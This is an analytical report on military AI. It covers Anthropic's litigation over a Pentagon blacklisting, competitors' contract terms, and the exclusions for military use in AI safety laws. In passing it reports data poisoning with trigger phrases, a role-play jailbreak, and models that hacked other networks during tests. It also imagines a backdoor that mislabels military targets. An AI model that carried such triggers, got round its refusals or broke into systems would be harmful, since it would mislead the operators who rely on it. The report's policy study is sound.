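The San Francisco ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Washington ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own supply chain. Both rulings can apply at once because the 2018 law is broader, but the courts disagree about the Pentagon's motive.

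*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, gives the fullest account of the appeals court's reasoning and quotes the opinion at length. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the Pentagon will need newer versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes each version's behaviour through training. It accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

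On that reading, training refusals into a model can count as manipulation, yet refusals are the only limit a company can enforce on a network it can't see. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some things, so the ruling could reach far beyond Anthropic. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk designation.

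The majority had a reasonable concern, since a commander needs to know that software won't refuse a task halfway through a battle. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other such models. The Pentagon also tests each new version before approving it, which should catch many unwanted refusals.

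On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because the court has reversed similar pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

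### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three forbidden uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract language OpenAI published is weaker. It allows use for "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so the clause may forbid very little.

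OpenAI says the contract locks in the rules as they stood when it was signed, even if the government later relaxes them. The published text only partly supports this, because it gives the directive's date in a sentence about testing but not in the clause on human control. This could matter soon, because Trump has ordered a rewrite of the directive. Other parts of the contract might settle the question, but in the copy The Intercept obtained, the government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section.

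OpenAI's technical limits are more convincing. It supplies the model only through the cloud, so a drone that has lost its radio link can't use it. OpenAI also runs its own monitoring programs and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the military, so it should see much more of how the model is used than Anthropic could. But a cloud model can still recommend targets before a drone takes off, and the engineers' job includes making the system useful to combat commands. If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract, though it would have to consider what happened to Anthropic.

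On 2 March OpenAI added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through data that the government buys. Amodei had called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone of the memo, which he called an out-of-date assessment.

Google signed a classified agreement in April that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", a day after more than 580 employees had urged it to refuse. The agreement also states that the system is not meant for domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons or target selection unless people have "appropriate" oversight and control, according to The Next Web. But Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety settings at the government's request, Tom's Hardware reports. Alex Turner, a researcher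 at Google DeepMind, complained that the company was relying on "aspirational language", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google set a firmer limit than these contract terms when it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone-swarm software after an internal ethics review.

xAI apparently accepted "all lawful use" at every level of classification, though that rests on Axios's unnamed sources. It also entered the drone contest.

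In February an official admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly, but by May the Pentagon had approved AI from eight companies for secret and more highly classified networks, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Anthropic's refusal therefore probably changed which models the military uses more than what it does with them. The refusal also made the terms public, which may have helped bring about OpenAI's surveillance amendment.

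### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses AI. Unlike a president, the head of a software company can't be voted out by the public. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, said that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). Michael also claimed that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits, which, if true, would have been a poor arrangement in a war.

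However, a company that states its terms before a sale isn't vetoing an operation. The Pentagon can buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The argument also assumes the law is adequate. Congress has passed few specific limits on military AI, so "all lawful uses" leaves much of the decision to rules the Pentagon writes for itself.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) based the two limits on different arguments. On surveillance, he argued that the law has fallen behind because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a picture of a person's whole life. This is a good reason for Congress to change the law. Until it does, a company's contract is a stopgap that protects people only from that company's model.

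Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough and the necessary oversight did not exist. Heather Roff, who drafted the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, similarly told WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* that language models can go only so far in high-stakes operations.

Even a very rare failure becomes likely over enough decisions. A source asked Axios whether a one-in-a-million chance of unpredictable behaviour would be acceptable. If a model made a million independent decisions with that failure rate, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63 percent. Whether that is tolerable depends on what fails and on how often people fail at the same task.

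The reliability argument will weaken as models improve, and Anthropic and the Pentagon may disagree about when a model is reliable enough. Neither is an ideal judge, because Anthropic has a reputation to protect and the Pentagon wants the capability. Published tests by an independent body would be better evidence than either side's assurances.

Other critics think the dispute made both companies look more restrained than they are. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that Anthropic and OpenAI had proclaimed "firm red lines" long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. "Autonomous systems" could also mean software agents or supply robots, so the phrase doesn't prove that the companies were building weapons. But the broader criticism is fair. Amodei's statement lists operational planning and cyber operations among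 Claude's uses, and Roff said Claude had been part of the Maven Smart System since 2024 or 2025. Anthropic can consistently help people plan air strikes while refusing to power weapons that choose their own targets, but helping with strikes puts it much closer to the killing than its two limits might suggest.

### Nuclear support, interrogation and drones

The table applies the companies' limits to six possible uses. The entries are inferences from the published or reported wording, and other contract terms could change them.

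| Use | Anthropic's two limits | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising warnings in a nuclear crisis | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Launching a nuclear weapon with no human decision | Probably barred | Barred if the rules require human approval | Discouraged |
| Questioning a foreign prisoner | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Deciding alone to intern a foreign civilian | Allowed | Barred if the rules require a human decision | Allowed |
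| Recommending targets to an officer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed with "appropriate" oversight |
| Choosing and attacking targets with no human | Barred | Barred where the rules require human control | Discouraged without "appropriate" oversight |

In nuclear command, the limits cover the launch decision, which officials already promise to leave to people. The limits do not stop a model from overstating a threat in a summary that reaches the president. They also allow Claude to be used in missile defence, which Anthropic says it accepted.

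The companies' limits on military use barely cover interrogation. Anthropic's surveillance limit and OpenAI's surveillance amendment protect Americans, but most prisoners of the US military are foreigners. Training a model to refuse might stop it from threatening a prisoner, but such refusals can be easy to get around. Zhan and colleagues did so by telling chatbots to play a detective. A company could close much of this gap with a clause that bans coercion and requires the machine to identify itself, but these companies' public terms contain no such clause.

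Anthropic's best-known limit concerns drones, but a small classifier usually guides them rather than a large language model, so a ban on using Claude in autonomous weapons would not affect the Hornet or the Molniya. The limit matters more for a future system in which a language model directs many drones at once, or for targeting software if human approval became a formality.

Companies that make general-purpose parts have even less control, as the Nvidia computers in Russia's Molniya drones show.

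## Do AI safety rules neglect military systems, and why?

AI safety rules are laws and agreements that require or ask developers to test their models, explain how they manage severe risks and report dangerous incidents. *Potential loopholes in new European legislation*, by the civil society group ECNL and Stop Killer Robots, criticises the main European texts for excluding military and national security uses. The criticism is accurate, and the American rules do little more to cover these uses. But weapons had their own rules long before AI safety rules existed, so a military system that AI safety law leaves out may still be governed by those older rules.

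### What the scope clauses exclude

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a government or a company runs them (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). A classifier that a company sells only to an army is therefore outside the Act. If a police force later uses the classifier to watch a football crowd, the Act applies to that use, under *Recital 24* of its explanatory preamble. The Act also covers a product sold to both civilians and soldiers, but not the army's own use of it.

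The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence entirely, according to the European Commission (2025). It also excludes national security activities, on the understanding that governments still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. An army's prison camp would probably count as defence, and questioning by an intelligence service as national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security exemption "blanket" because it covers anyone who does the work, including private contractors.

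California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

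Even without those exceptions, California's SB 53 would probably not cover a strike like the one on the Minab school. It counts deaths only if a model helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it, or escapes its developer's control. Software that recommends a target to an officer does none of these. Lawmakers amended New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow SB 53 closely, so it probably treats federal activity in much the same way.

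The two newest texts are voluntary. One is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. Under the accord, companies should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The controls should address cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, complains that the accord does not deal with autonomous drones or legally compel the companies to act. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

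The French presidency published the other voluntary text that November, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Nine governments and nine companies signed it, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Call covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over models, but doesn't mention military use, although its signatories include two nuclear powers, Britain and France.

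| Text | Binding? | Military use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Excluded if exclusively for military, defence or security purposes |
| Council of Europe convention | On states that join | Defence excluded, security largely excluded |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Risks from lawful federal activity excluded |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Probably as in California |
| White House accord | No | No reported mention |
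| Paris Call | No | Unmentioned |

Several of these texts mention weapons, but mainly as something a terrorist or criminal might build with a model's help. None of the six sets a rule for a government that uses the same model to choose targets. That use is not necessarily exempt, however. The Paris Call covers frontier models in general, so a company could choose to apply its promises to a copy on a military network.

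### One model on two networks

Suppose a company offers a model as a chatbot in Europe and California and installs a copy on a classified Pentagon network. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, the company has signed both voluntary texts. The table shows which duties still apply to the Pentagon copy. The entries are inferences from the texts, and a contract could add duties.

| Duty or promise | Consumer chatbot | Classified copy |
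|---|---|---|
| Assess severe risks (AI Act, SB 53) | Applies | Benefits from the same tests if the model is unchanged |
| Tell people they are talking to a machine (AI Act) | Applies | Does not apply |
| Report serious incidents (AI Act, SB 53) | Applies | Hard to enforce if the incident is secret |
| Let an outsider audit the controls (White House accord) | Promised | Unclear |
| Be able to shut the model down (Paris Call) | Promised | Only if the company controls the copy |
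| Pass a weapon review (Directive 3000.09) | Does not apply | Only if the model is part of an autonomous weapon |
| Obey the law of war | Rarely relevant | Binds the people who use the model |

The pre-release tests in the first row give the military some protection, because a developer that finds its model inventing sources or helping with nerve agents can fix the problem in both the civilian and military versions. But the tests become less informative if the company retrains the military version. The Intercept obtained two documents in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. If a contract did contain one, civilian tests of the model's refusals would reveal little about the version that soldiers used.

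Incident reporting is less likely to work for military AI. A consumer who gets a dangerous answer can complain, post it online or sue, but an intelligence analyst may be forbidden to tell the developer about a similar answer, and the developer may have no other way to learn about it.

Civilian and military rules differ on how freely developers can shut down their models. The Paris Call asks developers to be able to stop models "within their control". President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security restricts changes that vendors make without the federal government's knowledge and approval. An analysis by China's Fudan University cites the Council on Foreign Relations' view that the clause responds to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The White House apparently wants vendors to have less freedom to interrupt or weaken a model during a mission. Each rule makes sense by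 itself, but a company that follows both would be able to shut down a model for its civilian customers and might need permission to do so for the military.

*The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article by Vogiatzoglou on the legal site Verfassungsblog, points out that EU data protection law still covers many of the systems that the AI Act exempts. The main exceptions are systems that use no personal data or only data about people outside the EU, who include most of the people a European army is likely to target or capture abroad.

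The European Union's AI Act also does not yet fully apply to civilian systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act's military exclusion therefore removes fewer working safeguards now than it will once those duties apply.

### Flaws that travel with the model

In *Mind the Gap*, a 2024 paper, Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that commercial models bring their weaknesses into military systems. One weakness is that developers train these models on enormous amounts of text and images from the internet, where an enemy can plant material that makes a model misbehave. Military users who buy the finished model can't easily check its training data.

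The same data contain personal details about ordinary people, which a model could help turn into intelligence for surveillance or targeting. An enemy with access to a similar model could do the same. Khlaaf and colleagues concluded that armed forces may have to keep their AI separate from commercial models, and keep personal data out of those models. They also argued that policymakers had concentrated on whether AI could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and had neglected its present use in surveillance and targeting. The scope clauses largely support this second argument.

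One experiment gives some support to the worry about planted data. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The number was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), even though the larger models had learned from far more text. An attacker may therefore not need to control a large share of the internet. An officer would notice gibberish at once, but the experiment didn't test for much more dangerous behaviour, such as a hidden rule that made a model describe one type of missile launcher as a civilian lorry.

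Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies whose models had broken into other firms' networks during tests were questionable partners for building military safeguards. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with The Intercept's lawsuit, said the technology that was "autonomously hacking websites" weeks earlier was also informing the Pentagon's decisions. The risk depends on what the military's copy of a model can do. One that only summarises documents can mislead an analyst but can't break into anything, but an agent that can operate other military software might work around a restriction as the models in those tests did.

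OpenAI replied that its tools support legitimate national security work, including cyber defence, and refuse uses that cross its published limits. This doesn't answer the objection about hidden flaws, because a model that refuses to direct a weapon can still make a summarising error that leads to an air strike.

A better reply is that a model built only for the military would also have flaws, and far fewer users to discover them. Millions of people use commercial models every day, and armies already rely on commercial chips and operating systems. A separate model would probably also be weaker, since even a large defence ministry would struggle to match the leading companies' spending on computing and staff. This is a good argument for using commercial models for paperwork and translation, but it is much less convincing for targeting. Consumers hardly ever ask a chatbot to tell a barracks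 from a school in an infrared image, so civilian use would reveal little about how often the model gets that wrong.

Khlaaf also criticised the companies' risk forecasts for offering little evidence and leaning towards "speculative 'existential' risks". That seems partly unfair, because AI safety researchers had long warned that models might take harmful actions nobody had asked for, and the break-ins Khlaaf cites are an example. But the companies can be right about loss of control and still give too little attention to ordinary targeting errors.

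### How much attention does military AI get?

There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of AI safety papers or funding that goes to military uses. Any figure would depend heavily on how the work is classified. Kenneth Payne's nuclear games with language models, for example, could count as AI safety research, strategic studies or both.

International meetings are easier to compare. The table shows how many states backed some of the main texts.

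| Text | Subject | States in support |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, 2023 | Military AI | About 60 |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Safety of advanced AI | 28, plus the EU |
| UN committee resolution, October 2026 | Autonomous weapons | 163 |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Safety of advanced AI | 9 |

By this crude measure, military AI gets more diplomatic attention than general AI safety. The comparison somewhat overstates that attention, because every UN member can vote on a resolution, while fewer governments were invited to back the other texts, and a vote requires little of a government. Still, governments are clearly discussing military AI, mostly in meetings separate from those on general AI safety.

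The agendas of the AI safety summits are weaker evidence of neglect than they first appear, because the Paris summit in February 2025 spent little time on any kind of risk. Discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised", according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Participants presented work on security threats and company safety plans in nearby hotels. France held a separate event on military AI that week and published a declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that Britain refused to sign the summit's main declaration partly because it did not address national security.

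Government AI institutes give national security a lot of attention. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 and said it would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. In the United States, a June 2026 order encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The period was 90 days in earlier drafts.

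Most of the institutes' published work concerns what criminals, terrorists or hostile states could do with a model. There is little public sign that they evaluate the targeting or intelligence tools their own armed forces use. They may evaluate some in secret, but a civilian institute would need an invitation from the military to test them.

### Weapons already have rules

The strongest defence of the exclusions is that other rules already limit military AI. The Geneva Conventions and their protocols govern attacks and the treatment of prisoners, and the Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. UN talks on these weapons began in 2014. The European Commission published its white paper on AI in February 2020 and its draft AI Act in April 2021, according to the legal note *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*. Military autonomy was therefore on the regulatory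 agenda several years before consumer AI.

The civilian effort then moved much faster. EU lawmakers took a little over three years to turn the draft into law, while the CCW's parties took more than a decade to agree to write an instrument that may not be binding. The military talks started earlier, which is good evidence that governments noticed the problem but doesn't show that they solved it.

AI safety campaigners have also addressed weapons. More than 300 prominent figures backed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a proposal for international limits on unacceptable AI risks that lists international security among its concerns. Its suggested limits include bans on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and on lethal weapons without meaningful human control. The experiments that put language models in charge of nuclear powers also drew heavily on AI safety methods.

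There are signs of caution inside the American government too. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the June 2026 order and the memorandum that followed it. Both also aim to speed up the adoption of AI, so the caution may not go very far. Congress has separately required the Pentagon to set up a committee to assess where AI is heading, analyse its risks and develop policies for adopting it (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, but it has no power to stop a particular system.

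Military rules are most useful when the AI is in a weapon. A drone that chooses its own targets may be outside the AI Act, but it still needs a legal review and, in the United States, usually senior approval. A language model that summarises intelligence for a targeting team can fall outside both the AI Act, because its use is military, and weapons policy, because it is not a weapon. The same is true of a chatbot that questions prisoners. The charge of neglect is therefore much more convincing for these systems than for armed drones.

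### Why the exclusions exist

A useful explanation has to show why military AI gets weaker safety rules than civilian AI, not just why AI in general is hard to regulate, for reasons such as lobbying and how fast the technology changes.

European AI rules leave out military systems in large part because of how legal powers are divided. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, and Recital 24 of the AI Act cites this to justify the military exclusion. The recital also describes public international law as a more appropriate framework for military AI. The Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes national defence from its work, so its AI convention does too. American states face a similar limit because they can't regulate how federal forces fight.

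But lawmakers still chose how wide to make the exclusions. ECNL (2023) argued that human rights treaties let governments restrict some rights for national security only when the restriction is clear in law, necessary and proportionate. Those treaties don't exempt security agencies altogether. Vogiatzoglou notes that when a government imposes security duties on private companies in a field touching EU law, the EU's top court can review those duties. The same article's abstract, posted elsewhere under the title *The AI Act National Security Exception*, goes further and says the exception contradicts earlier EU case law. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the convention's exemptions as the usual concession needed to satisfy many nations. The EU's founding treaties made some exclusion likely, and bargaining among governments probably made it wider.

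This explanation doesn't apply to the United States, because Congress has ample power to regulate the Pentagon and already uses it in the annual defence acts. Congress could require military language models to undergo the same tests that California requires of commercial ones.

Secrecy is a further obstacle because many AI safety rules depend on publication. Even after suing, The Intercept had received nothing on Google or xAI comparable to the oversight section in OpenAI's contract, though the government had not yet handed over the two companies' agreements for classified networks. A system of public reports like California's would not work under these conditions. However, people with security clearances could still inspect military AI. Britain, for example, has a defence nuclear safety regulator for reactors and weapons that civilian inspectors can't fully oversee. Secrecy therefore doesn't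 explain why governments have created so few military equivalents of civilian AI rules.

American officials often give rivalry as a reason for speed. The White House memorandum accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that agreements with eight companies put advanced AI "directly in the hands of our warfighters". Mahmood calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side might be safer if everyone slowed down but fears slowing down alone. Mahmood writes that some American hawks want a lead of up to two years before negotiating with China.

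Mahmood also argues that arms control has worked only between equals, or when the weaker side gave up hope of catching up. That is a little too strong. In 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, yet the two agreed, with Britain, to stop testing them in the atmosphere. But the treaty allowed underground tests, so it supports Mahmood's broader point that rivals rarely give up a major advantage.

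Rivalry explains American policy better than it explains European law. The Commission's draft of April 2021 already excluded systems used exclusively for military purposes, more than a year before ChatGPT started the present race among AI companies. Member states later widened the exclusion to national security. Companies also argue that civilian rules would help China get ahead, yet Europe and California adopted some anyway. The argument probably carries more weight for weapons because a country that falls behind could lose a war, which is worse than losing revenue from chatbots.

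Consumer harm puts pressure on lawmakers that military harm often doesn't. California passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025 after families had sued AI companies over teenagers' suicides. The EU's July 2026 amendment bans apps that make fake nude images of real people. In both cases the victims were voters or their children, and they could name the company responsible. The deaths at Minab were just as visible, but the victims' families can't vote in American elections and would struggle to sue in American courts. The difference seems to be political and legal power rather than publicity. This is an inference from a few cases. Minab has also at least led senators to press Hegseth.

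Revenue from military contracts is a weak explanation for the neglect. Mahmood reports that Anthropic's leaked stock-market filing showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, so even the full $200 million of its Pentagon contract would have covered only 2.5 percent of the loss. That is too little to make the contract essential, though later deals may be larger. Companies have a stronger reason to keep the government's goodwill, because the government can threaten their other business, as it did with Anthropic. Fear of losing that goodwill might make a company less willing to ask for strict military rules, but there is little direct evidence that it has.

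Experts in arms control and AI safety also tend to work in different places. Diplomats and lawyers discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, while developers and computer scientists discuss model testing at AI summits. The joint article by ECNL and Stop Killer Robots is a useful exception. This separation may be as much a result of the legal exclusions as a cause of them. A company lawyer working on AI Act compliance has little professional reason to learn about weapon reviews, because the Act excludes military systems.

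Within military AI, detention gets even less attention than targeting. Pejic explained in an article for the Lieber Institute that planners care more about targeting and companies expect little profit from detention. The Pentagon's budget requests are consistent with this. It asked for tens of billions of dollars for drones in 2027, and no comparable request for software to manage prisoners is public.

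Pejic thinks the delay could be useful because it gives governments time to decide whether to use AI on prisoners. But low profits would protect prisoners only from tools that are expensive to develop. An army could quite cheaply adapt a risk score from civilian courts or a chatbot from a call centre, without waiting for a company to build tools for prison camps.
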